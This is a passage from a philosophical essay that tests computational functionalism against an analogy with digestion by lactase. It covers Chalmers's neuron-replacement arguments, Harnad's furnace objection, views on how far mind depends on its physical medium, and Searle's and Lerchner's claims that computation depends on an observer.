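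Chalmers limits the change to about a tenth of the brain because replacing half might create a new person, who couldn't be expected to notice a change. With this limit, the argument can't rule out very small differences in experience. If a neural brain produced an experience of dark red and a silicon one produced a slightly darker red, the change at each stage could be too small to notice. He also admits that the switch can't test a brain that runs at a different speed, because a slow circuit wouldn't work inside a fast brain. He suggests using a slowed-down brain instead, and thinks it would be odd if speed alone could change red to blue.

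These loopholes are small, and the conclusion applies even to some strange systems. Chalmers also imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny demon that does the same work. The demons then take over one another's jobs until a single demon maintains the whole causal pattern by making marks on paper. This system closely resembles Searle's room. Chalmers thinks it would still have the original brain's experiences, though the demon wouldn't share them.

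### Harnad's furnace

When the *Journal of Cognitive Science* finally published Chalmers's 1993 paper, it invited commentaries. One was by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who had earlier argued that virtual organisms aren't alive. In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, Harnad (2012) accepts that a computer can model almost any physical process closely enough to explain it, but denies that such a model has the causal powers of the original. A simulated furnace can't heat a real house, and the equation x² + y² = r² isn't round, although it captures everything about the shape of a circle.

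Harnad says that nobody makes this mistake about furnaces, hearts or planets because we can see, for example, that a mechanical heart pumps blood and a simulated one doesn't. Brains produce behaviour and have electrical and chemical activity, which other people can observe, but they also produce feeling, which only the person who has it can observe. If feeling depended on some physical property in the way that heating does, a simulated brain would lack it just as a simulated furnace lacks heat, but nobody could tell from outside.

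The subject of Chalmers's experiment also couldn't tell us whether switching circuits changed their experience. The spare circuit must have the same effects as the original, so the person would report the same thing whatever happened to their experience. Harnad concludes that Chalmers derives from his premise only what he had already assumed in it.

The lactase automaton shows how strong this objection is. Suppose a sensor on a real active site sends a pulse down a wire whenever glucose leaves. The chip's glucose wire sends the same pulse, and a signal from the active site keeps the chip in step with the enzyme. A switch connects one wire or the other to a counter. When we flip the switch, the counter keeps counting as before. If the counter were our only evidence, we might conclude that the chip was making glucose. We can rule this out by testing the milk, but there is no similar test for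 feeling.

Harnad holds only that a mind may need some physical property beyond the computation. He calls this view "dynamism" and distinguishes it from "neuralism", the view that a mind needs particular features of brains. The missing property might not be biological, so an artificial brain of some other kind might have it. This puts him near the weak conclusion, that not every material will do. He also thinks that a machine able to do everything a person can do would need real sensors and moving parts, which, like a stomach, are not computational. He doubts that the brain divides neatly into a computing core and the equipment that connects it to the world.

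### Could such a switch go unnoticed?

Chalmers had answered part of this objection before Harnad made it. He says that if noticing is something the brain does, then no noticing happens when the switch flips, because the brain does nothing different. If noticing is something extra, it is a very "thin" event that changes nothing else in the brain and that the person can't mention.

He makes a similar reply to Searle, who had imagined a patient going blind as silicon replaced the brain. The patient wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly describe a red object. Chalmers asks which part of the system could have the wish to cry out. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when the patient saw normally, and Searle is unlikely to say that the silicon has the wish. So if the visual experience has gone, the patient doesn't know it.

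Harnad replies that we have no reason to call the difference thin. If one circuit produced feeling and the other didn't, the difference might be as great as that between day and night. He adds that noticing feels like something, so we can't assume that computation alone could do it.

Harnad's example is easier to accept than Chalmers's. If a flip removed all feeling, nobody would be left to be wrong about it, just as nobody notices falling into a dreamless sleep. In Chalmers's experiment, the switch changes only a small part of the brain, and the person may be awake and staring at the apple. A conscious person missing a change from red to blue is much stranger. The comparison with the counter also fits less well here, because a counter has no access to glucose, whereas people seem to have some access to their own experiences.

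But Harnad is right that the subject's report can't settle anything. Chalmers suggests that if surgeons ever performed the experiment, the subject would report a constant red, and that this evidence would be hard to dispute. However, the set-up guarantees that the subject would report this whichever theory is true.

The argument therefore depends on (6), the claim that an attentive person would notice. Chalmers supports it by appealing to ordinary experience: people who are rational and paying attention can usually tell what they are experiencing. He mentions that experience fades as we fall asleep, but points out that the way the brain works changes too. The same is true of the other familiar cases. When the apple really changes colour, both the experience and the organisation of the brain's activity change, and we notice. So no familiar case shows what we would notice if the experience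 changed and the organisation didn't.

There is also a reason to think the person wouldn't notice the change. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, point out that a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change. To notice that the apple has turned blue, the person has to compare how it looks now with how it looked a moment ago. Van Heuveln and colleagues argue that remembering a colour uses some of the same machinery as seeing one. If the switch replaces that machinery, the person will see blue and remember blue, and will think the apple has always looked that way.

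This seems a good reply to the switch, though it depends on a theory of memory that could be wrong. Another drawback is that it implies someone's memory of a colour they saw a second ago could be completely wrong even if their brain is working properly.

Chalmers points out that the molecules in our neurons change all the time while the neurons carry on doing the same job. If the material affected experience, he argues, our own experiences of colour might be changing now without our noticing. He thinks function is the only principled place to draw the line, so no change of material matters as long as the function stays the same.

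Chemistry gives a principled reason why some replacements for a digestive enzyme work and others don't. The gut constantly replaces its lactase, and the new molecules split lactose exactly as the old ones did. Lactase from a fungus also works, despite many differences in its structure, but a metal part with the same three states does not. A defender of the analogy can say that there is a similar distinction among replacements for neurons, though nobody has yet identified the property that a replacement would need to keep.

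Harnad's comparison with heat has a weakness as well. A furnace's heat affects things other than whoever feels it, since it melts ice and moves a thermometer. On Harnad's view, feeling could disappear without any change in what the brain's parts do to one another or to the body. He admits that feeling then seems to cause nothing, and that this problem may be unsolvable. Chalmers faces the problem too, but Harnad can't use heat to make the missing feeling seem ordinary, because heat that affected nothing would be very strange.

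### Fading without pale colours

According to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), Chalmers has since come to think that the fading qualia argument is the stronger of his two. Memory is less of a problem for it, because Joe only has to know how the uniforms look to him now, not notice a change.

Mogensen argues that Joe may not be seeing pale pink. In his analogy, admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle gradually replace the bronze with gold. Halfway through, it is unclear whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it has not started to become a bronze of someone else. Similarly, if an experience is a pattern of activity in a brain, then halfway through the surgery it may be unclear whether Joe still has the original vivid experience, but he does not have a paler one to be wrong about.

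Mogensen offers another example for those who think there must be a sharp cut-off. Suppose someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing less hard each time. The writing, which this report would call the vehicle, fades until nothing is left, but the socks it represents never become a duller yellow. If experience works like that, vivid colours could disappear abruptly as the brain underlying them gradually stopped being a brain.

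Mogensen's reply assumes that consciousness either has borderline cases or ends suddenly, and Chalmers finds both implausible. It also assumes that consciousness depends on the brain as a whole. Otherwise a surgeon could replace only the neurons for vision and leave a person who heard the crowd normally, saw nothing, and sincerely described the uniforms. Something similar happens in Anton syndrome, in which people who have lost their sight insist that they can see. Chalmers says such patients aren't reasoning properly, whereas Joe is. Block replies that Joe's ability to report his own experience has failed badly, and that we can't call it healthy just because it has the same organisation as a healthy one.

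### The premise to deny

Chalmers identifies a clear sense in which minds could differ from digestion, and his chain of automata explains why a computer would then have a real mind rather than a simulation of one. His arguments about replacement show that denying this has an unwelcome consequence. Harnad shows that this consequence isn't a contradiction, and that no report would reveal a missing feeling.

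Someone who thinks that experience is like digestion has to deny (6) and say that a rational, attentive person could fail to notice a large change in their own experience if their brain's organisation stayed the same. Denying that chips could ever match neurons isn't enough. As Mogensen notes, Chalmers claims only that *if* a silicon brain had the same organisation, it would have the same experiences, and that could be true even if no such brain were possible.

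For remembering and believing, (6) is irrelevant, because Chalmers's argument about those states doesn't mention noticing. To resist that argument, a defender of the digestion analogy would need to deny that the causal roles of these states consist in a pattern alone. The defender could instead accept that premise and apply the analogy only to feeling. Searle couldn't limit the analogy in this way, because the man in his room is supposed to lack understanding.

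## The view that mental roles are functional but not computational

Chalmers's argument about memory and belief works only if the causal roles of those states consist only of a pattern, and many causal roles involve more. Biochemists name enzymes after the reactions they speed up, so an enzyme that splits lactose counts as a lactase, whether it comes from a person or a fungus. This definition is functional, but a computer chip doesn't meet it because it doesn't split lactose. Someone could define mental states in the same way, agreeing with functionalists that pain is whatever plays the role of pain, and with Searle that running a program isn't enough to play that role.

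### What a causal role can mention

Functionalists often write out causal roles with a method that comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. We list the causes and effects of pain, then put a placeholder where the word "pain" was:

There is an x such that tissue damage causes x, and x causes groaning and avoidance.

Pain is then whatever fits x. (A serious version would need many placeholders, because pain also causes other mental states, such as the wish for it to stop.) "Tissue damage", "groaning" and "avoidance" keep their ordinary meanings. We can do the same for lactase:

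There is an x such that lactose and water go into x, and glucose and galactose come out.

The enzyme fits. The three-state chip doesn't, because no lactose goes into it. It fits only if we replace the substances with placeholders as well:

There are an x, an input I and outputs O₁ and O₂ such that I goes into x, and O₁ and O₂ come out.

In *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, Schwitzgebel distinguishes three views that treat these formulas differently. *Bare functionalism* is functionalism with nothing added, so it can keep concrete words like "groaning". *Computational functionalism* replaces them all, because the same computation can have any inputs and outputs. *Digital computational functionalism* adds that the computation has to be digital. (A comment under the essay suggests that these last two views may collapse into each other, since a digital machine can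 approximate an analog one very closely.)

A functionalist who does not claim that mental roles are computational can require a mind to have real effects. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots can throw water balloons and cook turkeys, and Schwitzgebel says a functionalist is free to think that these abilities matter to having a mind.

The requirement that pain cause behaviour such as groaning and avoidance may matter less than it seems. It excludes a program on a laptop, but not the same program in a robot that screams and pulls its hand off the stove. It also has trouble with paralysed people in pain, who neither groan nor avoid anything. We could say that they would groan if a surgeon repaired their nerves, but the laptop would also scream if someone plugged in a speaker. Lewis had a better answer, that paralysed people are in pain because they are in the state that makes most people groan.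 But this might also imply that a laptop is in pain if it runs the program that makes most robots scream.

A requirement about what happens inside the mind would exclude more. Schwitzgebel points out that a bare functionalist can also hold that some of the causal relations inside a mind aren't computational. Suppose part of what makes a state hunger is that a certain hormone binds to certain cells in the brain. A robot with a chip in place of the hormone could then complain and get food from the fridge without being hungry. This is the closer parallel to digestion, because lactase is also an internal part that has to act on a particular substance.

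### Functionalism without computationalism

In *The Mind as Neural Software?*, Piccinini treats computational functionalism as a combination of functionalism and *computationalism*, the view that the brain's functional organisation is computational.

Someone can accept either claim without the other. They could think that the brain computes but that pain is a particular physical state of it, not a role that other things might play. Or they could think that the mind is the brain's organisation and that this organisation is no more computational than a stomach's. Piccinini says that the philosopher Paul Churchland overlooked the second option. Churchland argued in 2005 that functionalism is false because the brain is a network and not something like a Turing machine. If he is right about the brain, he has refuted one theory of how it is organised, but the mind could still be the brain's organisation.

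Putnam took several years to join the claim that mental states are functional with the claim that they are computational. In 1960 he compared mental states with the states of a Turing machine, because both are defined by their causes and effects, but he did not say they were the same thing. Later he allowed that the mind might be "quite different and more complicated" than a Turing machine. He did not conclude until 1967 that mental states are the states of a probabilistic Turing machine, whose next state depends partly on chance.

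Piccinini suspects that this conclusion rested partly on Putnam's belief that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. If so, the conclusion is much weaker than it sounds, because it applies to stomachs as well as minds.

### Three strengths of dependence

If a mental role does depend on its vehicles, the dependence could have any of three strengths. Digestion provides an example of each.

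Digestion is by definition the breakdown of food, so no discovery about silicon could lead to a chip that digests voltages.

Natural law can limit what fills a role even when the role's definition doesn't, because some materials lack the necessary powers. The definition "splits lactose quickly at body temperature" doesn't mention a glutamate, and other molecules might meet it, but no arrangement of glass marbles will.

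A process can depend on its material in practice because other materials would do the job but take too much time or energy. Water alone can break the bonds in a protein, but this takes centuries, so a person who relied on it to digest food would starve.

Dependence in practice doesn't threaten computational functionalism, since running a certain program might be enough for a mind even if it were impractical to run. Dependence by natural law threatens it only if other materials lack some power besides the power to carry out a computation. If only neurons could run the right program, running it might still be enough for a mind.

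Dependence by definition would refute computational functionalism outright, but it is hard to defend for minds. If hunger is by definition the action of a particular human hormone, then a Martian who hasn't eaten for a week isn't hungry. Functionalists adopted their view largely to avoid such conclusions. A definition that mentions a need for food, or damage to a body, is easier to accept because a Martian can meet it.

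### Does psychology need medium-independent descriptions?

Rescorla accepts that medium-independent descriptions are useful in computer science, where programmers seldom care about the hardware, but he doubts that psychology needs them. Psychologists who study vision describe how the brain gets from light on the retina to an estimate of an object's size, shape and colour. Neuroscientists then try to find out how neurons produce the estimate. Piccinini wants a third description, between these two, that mentions neither neurons nor what their activity represents. Rescorla suspects that this would be "an idle wheel", and he notes that Piccinini gives no example of such a description from a successful explanation in psychology.

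Piccinini gives a general argument that we can describe a computation by what it represents only if we can also describe it in some other way. Rescorla replies that the other description could simply be about neurons.

This reply seems right, but it doesn't show that minds depend to any degree on what carries them out. A description can be true even if no psychologist needs it, and a machine that satisfied it might have a mind. The descriptions that Rescorla prefers, such as "estimates the size of an object", also don't specify which materials could do the estimating. He removes one reason for thinking that minds are medium-independent, namely that the science of the mind already describes them that way.

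### Block on what lies beneath computation

In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026), Block goes further, arguing that consciousness may need a particular kind of realiser, or underlying mechanism. He calls this kind of realiser "subcomputational" because it lies beneath the computations it carries out.

Block's main candidate is the way nervous systems alternate between electricity and chemistry. A voltage travels along a neuron and makes it release a chemical at a synapse, the junction with the next cell, and the chemical changes that cell's voltage. Block points to comb jellies, whose nervous systems seem to be almost entirely electrical and which may belong to the oldest surviving branch of the animal family tree. The animals that people seriously consider conscious, from insects to mammals, all use both kinds of signal.

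In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) offers a less exciting explanation of why animals have chemical synapses. A purely electrical nervous system might be very fast but hard to rewire through experience, while chemical synapses are easy to adjust. If animals have chemical synapses because they help with learning, then learning may be what matters, and chips can do some learning too.

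Block's view is about mechanisms, though it is often mistaken for a view about materials. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he said, "I think it's the mechanisms that count." Neurons use ions (charged atoms) such as calcium and potassium, he explained, but different ions might work as well. He contrasted this with Seth's view, which he takes to be about the material itself, though *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* attributes to Seth a more moderate "substrate flexibility". So Block is suggesting dependence by natural law, and only the weak conclusion that not every material will work. He also told Carroll that he has no really strong evidence for a biological requirement and finds it only as plausible as the alternative.

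Block doesn't extend this to everything the mind does. He said a machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning. But a computer can simulate water freezing without anything freezing. He thinks we don't know whether consciousness is more like reasoning or freezing.

In *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post about Block's paper, SelfAwarePatterns objects that every realiser also fills a causal role one level down. For example, the chemical at a synapse realises a signal, but it also has the role of opening channels in the next cell. If that is true of every realiser, Block and the functionalists disagree only about which level of functioning matters. Block would then be a bare functionalist, even if he doesn't use the name. Pelczar, by contrast, reads him as saying that biology contributes something beyond any function.

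According to SelfAwarePatterns, Block answers that if we examine a process at lower and lower levels, we eventually reach one that isn't computational, unless the universe itself consists of information. Lactase's attack on a carbon atom supports this, since it has a causal role but isn't a computation. But the same is true of what electrons do in a transistor, so reaching a non-computational level doesn't show that the level matters. To show that, Block needs a mechanism that contributes to consciousness. He considers inhibition, in which one neuron reduces another's activity, but admits that electrical synapses can also inhibit neurons.

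### Can another material do the same job?

Cao starts from the functionalist premise that a mental state is what it does. In her 2022 paper *Multiple Realizability and the Spirit of Functionalism*, she argues that brains do so much, at such a small scale, that few other materials could do the same. Chirimuuta summarises some of her evidence in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*. Every neuron has a set of chemical sensors, and neurons also interact with glial cells, which neuroscientists have tended to ignore because they don't fire. Only the original chemistry seems able to reproduce all this efficiently.

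Some neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that passes through membranes to reach cells they have no synapse with, and that also widens blood vessels. This complicates the surgery Chalmers imagined, in which a wire replaces the chemical signal between two neighbouring chips. A wire to the next chip would have neither effect. Chalmers could add more wires and argue that once every cell is a chip, the gas has nothing left to act on. That seems a fair reply if the gas matters to the mind only because of what it makes other cells do.

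Commentators classify Cao's argument differently. Pelczar reads it as saying that only biological material can perform the functions a mind requires, which is dependence by natural law. Chirimuuta cites Cao for the claim that detailed simulations of brain chemistry need too much computing power to scale up to a whole circuit, which is dependence in practice. The evidence about sensors and glial cells supports the practical claim better, because it shows that a substitute would have to do a great deal but doesn't show that silicon couldn't do it.

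Cao influenced Godfrey-Smith, who recalls that she sat in on his philosophy of mind course at Harvard around 2006 and kept objecting to the idea that hardware doesn't matter. He now argues that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate of a brain in another material makes no sense. Two systems can be functionally similar only to some degree, and the degree depends on how closely we look. If a process takes a millisecond longer in a chip than in a neuron, the chip isn't doing exactly the same thing. As a surgeon replaces more neurons with chips, such differences accumulate, so Godfrey-Smith sees no reason to think experience stays the same.

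Chalmers argues that because neurons are noisy, an artificial part only has to give a result that the neuron might have given. Godfrey-Smith replies that this considers only one operation at a time. Neurons change as they work and don't respond to the same stimulus in the same way twice, so over time a small difference can change how the system responds to everything that follows.

Godfrey-Smith is probably right that no silicon part would match a neuron exactly. But a person's brain also changes from day to day, and tomatoes still look red to them. The mismatch would undermine Chalmers's argument only if a tiny difference in functioning made a large difference to experience, or if many tiny differences together did. Godfrey-Smith accepts that his point about similarity doesn't show that biological details matter, but he thinks it removes a bad reason for assuming that they don't.

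His positive case concerns large-scale electrical rhythms in the brain, such as those that scalp electrodes detect. One of his examples comes from Bruno van Swinderen's laboratory, where Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one, each flickering at its own rate. When a fly attends to an object, that object's flicker rate appears in the fly's brain activity. Flies normally prefer the larger object. The researchers then taught the flies to associate the smaller object with reward by using light to activate a reward circuit in their brains. After that, the flies were more likely to attend to the smaller object, and its flicker became synchronized with a faster rhythm, at 20 to 30 cycles per second, that the brain itself produces.

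The experiment connects these rhythms with attention in an animal that has no cortex. But the rhythms could be a by-product of attention, and attention is not the same as experience. Even if the rhythms are essential, they might matter because of their timing, which a computer could reproduce, or because of the electrical activity itself, which a computer could produce only with the right hardware. Godfrey-Smith favours the second option and thinks a conscious machine would need to be physically closer to a nervous system than today's computers are, though it might not have to be alive or made of the same materials. He offers this as a conjecture, in which consciousness again depends on hardware by natural law.

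### The cost of copying a brain

The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2022 that philosophers had forgotten about energy. He reasoned that processing information takes energy, and that how a system obtains and uses energy depends on its material, so processing information depends on its material too. He admitted that this isn't a strict proof. It shows that a brain and a computer each need some suitable material, not that they need the same one. His evidence concerns energy use, so it supports dependence in practice.

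Some of his figures suggest that energy use isn't fixed either. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and runs on about 20 watts. IBM's TrueNorth, a chip with a brain-like design, has a million artificial neurons and uses 70 milliwatts. Matching the brain's number of neurons would take 86,000 of these chips, which would use about 6,000 watts. That is 300 times what the brain uses, and the artificial neurons are far simpler than real ones. But it is far below the 2 megawatts that Chirimuuta quotes for a large computing cluster.

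Chirimuuta turns this kind of argument into a theory. She calls a system *practically medium-independent* if it meets two conditions:

1. Some formal description of the system could feasibly run on a fundamentally different material, such as silicon instead of living cells.
2. The description is rich enough to account for everything that scientists have found the system can do.

A laptop meets both conditions. With brains, coming closer to meeting one tends to mean falling further short of the other. Artificial neural networks run on silicon, but they leave out the brain's chemistry and reproduce only some of its abilities. A description of every molecule might capture all the abilities, but running it would take too much computing power.

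Chirimuuta's argument that brains can't meet both conditions begins with a forearm used to send signals. If we allow only "up" and "down", each position carries one bit of information. If the receiver can tell 16 angles apart, each position carries four bits. Using more of the arm's physical properties lets it carry more information but leads to more mistakes. Chirimuuta argues that because neurons use a lot of energy, evolution favoured brains that use their cells as fully as possible. But the more a system relies on the particular properties of its material, the harder it is to copy in another. In a 2024 commentary, she compares this to a code based on how sheep wander over a hillside. We could fence the sheep into fixed paths and then replace them with almost anything, but fences are expensive. Letting the sheep roam freely avoids that expense, but the code then depends on how sheep move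 and won't work with goats.

This explains well why brains are efficient, but it is less convincing as an argument that nothing else could do what they do. Muscle relies heavily on its own chemistry, yet electric motors can also lift things. A different material can sometimes achieve the same result less efficiently, and whether the inefficiency is acceptable has to be settled case by case.

Chirimuuta says that a computation would be effectively impossible by natural law if it needed vast enough resources, such as a computer the size of a planet and all the sun's energy for a billion years. Nobody has shown that copying a brain would require anything close to that, and she calls for estimates. She still concludes that human-like artificial intelligence on digital hardware isn't feasible. By this she means a system that gets the full range of human abilities, including consciousness, by approximating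 what the brain does. She allows that artificial neural networks may have an "alien" kind of intelligence, so their success at human tasks doesn't contradict her conclusion.

Even if she is right, brains aren't like stomachs in the way the digestion analogy requires. More electricity lets a computer copy more of what a brain does, but no amount will let it digest milk.

### Adding the missing detail

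A computational functionalist can answer many of these arguments by saying that the program should include any detail of the brain that makes a causal difference. In *Reality+*, Chalmers says that if a physical process affects how the brain functions, "it will be simulated". The simulation would therefore include timing and nitric oxide if they matter.

We can test this reply on lactase by starting with the three-state automaton and making it more detailed.

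| Detail added | What the program now gets right | Glucose made |
|---|---|---|
| The states of the active site | The order in which the two sugars leave | None |
| How long each state lasts | How quickly the enzyme works through a glass of milk | None |
| Temperature and acidity | Why cold milk takes longer | None |
| The position of every atom | Why the enzyme ignores maltose | None |

Each row improves the predictions without introducing any sugar. Adding detail to the formula for lactase specifies more about x and about how I leads to O₁ and O₂, but it doesn't change I back to lactose.

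Adding detail answers some objections. If a chip is wrong only because it is a millisecond slow, a faster chip will fix the problem. But added detail doesn't answer the objection that a mental role involves a particular physical quantity, as lactase's role involves lactose. If experience requires an actual electric field, a program that lists the field's strength at every point doesn't thereby produce experience, just as even the most detailed lactase program doesn't produce glucose.

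Piccinini presents Chalmers with a dilemma. If a system's causal organisation, described finely enough, captures everything that determines its behaviour, then it also captures the causal side of digestion, and minds are not special. If it leaves something out, as it must if digestion is more than organisation, then we have no reason to think that it includes everything minds need.

Chalmers can answer that organisation leaves out only the substances, which digestion needs and minds don't. If his reasons for treating minds as organisational invariants are good, the program needs only enough detail to capture the right pattern, but if those reasons fail, adding detail won't help.

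*Can artificial systems become conscious?* points out that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function, so a physical difference alone doesn't show that biology is necessary. The bare functionalist who defends the digestion analogy also has to say what in a mind corresponds to lactose. For hunger, candidates include blood sugar and the hormones that respond to it, but it is hard to think of any for the memory that your keys are in the drawer.

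## Whether running a program is a real instance or only a description

Animals digested food for hundreds of millions of years before anyone had a word for it. Some philosophers deny that a program could likewise run without anyone interpreting the machine, because they hold that its voltages count as zeros and ones only because someone treats them that way. This would be a problem for computational functionalism regardless of the brain's chemistry. A mind is presumably real whether or not anyone interprets it, so it can't consist of something that exists only under an interpretation.

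### Searle's wall

Searle argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), an address to the American Philosophical Association, that physical states are not symbols in themselves. He presented this as separate from the Chinese room, which was meant to show that symbols have no meaning in themselves, and said he should have seen the new argument ten years earlier.

If we open a computer, we find no zeros or ones, so we look for something that we can treat as zeros and ones. Almost anything will do. Block had described some gates that used 4 volts and 7 volts, and others that used cats, mice and cheese. Searle compares computers with carburettors, which can be made of brass or steel but not pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect. Pigeons could make up a computer because they would only have to behave in a way that someone can label.

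So far this is just medium independence, which Piccinini also considers the distinguishing feature of computing. But Searle draws two further conclusions. The first is that everything computes. He says the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same form as the program. On this definition, he adds, the stomach and the state of Kansas are digital computers too, so we learn nothing about the brain by calling it one.

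Searle concedes that a stricter definition of computation, requiring causal relations among the program's states, could probably rule out his example of a wall that runs a program. He therefore relies on his other conclusion, that a physical state is a computational state only relative to someone who gives it that role. We might find objects in nature with the shape of a chair, but they don't function as chairs until someone uses them that way. Digestion, photosynthesis and the pumping of blood don't depend on a user.

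Searle also argues that a running program has "no causal powers other than those of the implementing medium". He notes that this conflicts with how people talk, since we may say that pressing a key had a certain effect because the computer was running one text editor rather than another. Searle compares this with saying that a book begins with a passage about happy families because it is *Anna Karenina*. Both explanations work only because we know that someone wrote the book or program that way.

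John Searle argues that simulating something doesn't show how it works. A word processor simulates a typewriter very well, but nobody concludes that typewriters worked by running word processors. Similarly, a perfect simulation of a brain wouldn't prove that the brain runs the simulation's program.

Searle's claim that a program has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware running it is weaker. Digestion has no causal powers beyond those of the enzymes, acid and muscles involved, and it is still real. The same is true of the liquidity of water, which Searle himself compares with consciousness. His case therefore depends on his other claim, that physical states count as symbols only if someone interprets them that way.

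### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who was writing in a personal capacity, gives a more detailed version in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). He starts with the usual account of implementation, in which a mapping f pairs a machine's successive physical states, p and p′, with a program's states, A and A′:

f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′

Lerchner argues that because the machine contains only the physical states, f must be in the mind of a conscious being, whom he calls the *mapmaker*. The mapmaker already has concepts and assigns physical tokens to them.

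Lerchner accepts that a transistor can settle at 5 volts without anyone's help. He calls this discretisation, and distinguishes it from "alphabetisation", which is counting 5 volts as the symbol 1. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is physically real but makes no difference to the computation, because the mapmaker, who assigns the symbols, has decided that both voltages count as the same one. The "abstraction fallacy" is the mistake of thinking that the symbols were in the machine before anyone assigned them. Lerchner thinks people make the same mistake about neural networks, whose numbers also come from a fixed alphabet, and even about analog clocks, whose hands show three o'clock only to someone who can tell the time.

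If Lerchner is right, computational functionalists have the order wrong. They think that physical processes produce computation, which produces consciousness. He thinks that physical processes produce consciousness, and that conscious beings then form concepts and use them to set up computations. On his view, computation can't explain where consciousness came from.

This argument moves too quickly from the concept of computation to computation itself. The concept of digestion also depends on conscious beings, but an amoeba can digest a bacterium without them. To show that computation is different, Lerchner has to show that alphabetisation is part of the process and not just part of our description of it.

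His example of 2.0 and 2.1 volts doesn't show this, because chemists ignore small differences too. A lactose molecule in the pocket of an enzyme constantly bends and vibrates, and a chemist counts all of these states as "bound to lactose". This is reasonable because the differences rarely affect what happens next, and engineers ignore small differences in voltage for the same reason. If grouping voltages needs a mapmaker, so does grouping enzyme states, and then digestion depends on observers too.

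Lerchner uses photosynthesis as an example rather than digestion. He says that a graphics processor simulating photosynthesis won't make a single molecule of glucose. He also discusses artificial hearts, which really pump blood but don't release the hormones that a real heart does. An artificial heart therefore lacks only some of a real heart's functions, whereas the simulation makes no glucose at all.

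Like Searle, Lerchner doesn't restrict consciousness to living things. He allows that a synthetic system might be conscious, but says this would be because of "its specific physical constitution, never its syntactic architecture". *Position: Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (Bekkers and Ciaunica, 2026) instead treats self-maintaining life as the necessary physical sign of a conscious subject.

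### Vehicle causality and content causality

Lerchner also tries to separate simulation from instantiation by the kind of causation involved. A logic gate in a computer switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would switch in the same way if the voltage stood for nothing. Lerchner calls this *vehicle causality*, because the physical token alone causes the effect. In *content causality*, the cause is what a state means or how it feels, as when someone groans because something hurts. He says that vehicle causality drives simulation and content causality drives instantiation.

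Lerchner supports this with Kim's principle that physical events have physical causes (causal closure). Saying "I am in pain" is a physical event because it moves air. If the pain causes those words, Lerchner argues, the pain must be something physical.

Digestion doesn't fit this division if every instantiation needs content causality. Lactase splits lactose because of its vehicle properties, and nothing in the gut has any content. So digestion involves only vehicle causality, although it is one of the clearest cases of a real process.

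Lerchner also defines instantiating a process as replicating its own physical dynamics, and this definition gives the right answer. Lactase from a fungus replicates the dynamics of splitting lactose, while a graphics processor doesn't. But the definition doesn't refer to content or specify which physical dynamics make up a mind.

The digestion analogy supports only part of Lerchner's case. It shows that a program can track a physical process without reproducing it, but it can't show that minds involve a kind of causation that computers lack, because digestive systems also lack it.

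Lerchner's argument also requires neurons to differ from logic gates more than they seem to. A neuron fires when its voltage crosses a threshold, typically about −55 millivolts. A physiologist who traced the events from a burnt finger to a groan would find charged atoms crossing membranes, but no step at which the pain was an additional cause. Lerchner can reply that the pain consists of those physical events, so it needn't be an additional cause, but a functionalist can say the same about the voltages in a chip. Lerchner then has to explain why events in a neuron can make up a pain when events in a chip can't, and the terms "vehicle causality" and "content causality" only name that difference.

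Lerchner's reply to Chalmers's thought experiment about replacing neurons one by one has the same gap. He says that a chip that copies only a neuron's electrical firing is a "causally inert, syntactic simulation". But a chip that makes the surrounding neurons fire can't be causally inert. He also says that the chip lacks the metabolism that experience requires. That may be true, but it is a claim about biology, like Seth's, and doesn't follow from anything about symbols.

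### Changing the labels and changing the voltages

The electrical AND gate described earlier is a better example of how computation can depend on labels. It outputs 5 volts only when both of its inputs are at 5 volts. If we read 5 volts as 0 and 0 volts as 1, the same gate computes OR.

| Inputs | Output | 5 V read as 1 | 5 V read as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
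| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

In the last column, the output is 1 if at least one input is 1, so the circuit is now an OR gate, although nothing in it has changed. Lerchner makes a similar point with a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages, which could be read as a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices. He is arguing against Piccinini, who thinks that a machine's own organisation fixes what it computes.

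Relabelling can't change what an enzyme does. If everyone swapped the words "lactose" and "maltose", lactase would still split the sugar in milk and not the one from starch.

But relabelling the voltages doesn't change how the gate behaves. Its output is still high only when both inputs are high. If a mind consists of a pattern of cause and effect, as Chalmers thinks, this behaviour is what matters. Reading all the voltages in a silicon brain the other way round wouldn't change how they affect one another.

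We can check for such a pattern by interfering with the machine. The three-state lactase chip rests at 00 when no lactose signal arrives. If someone forces its second memory cell to 1, the chip goes from 01 to 10 and then back to 00, signaling one glucose and one galactose on the way. It does this whether or not anyone knows what the wires stand for. Searle's wall would fail this test. If we disturbed the molecules that supposedly correspond to pressing a key, we would have no reason to expect a letter to appear among the molecules that supposedly correspond to the screen.

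*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) turns this idea into an account of implementation. Roughly, a program describes a machine correctly if changing something in the program has the same result as making the matching change in the machine. This test excludes the wall, but several descriptions of one machine can pass it, as AND and OR both do for the gate. The paper ties the choice between them to what the machine's states represent.

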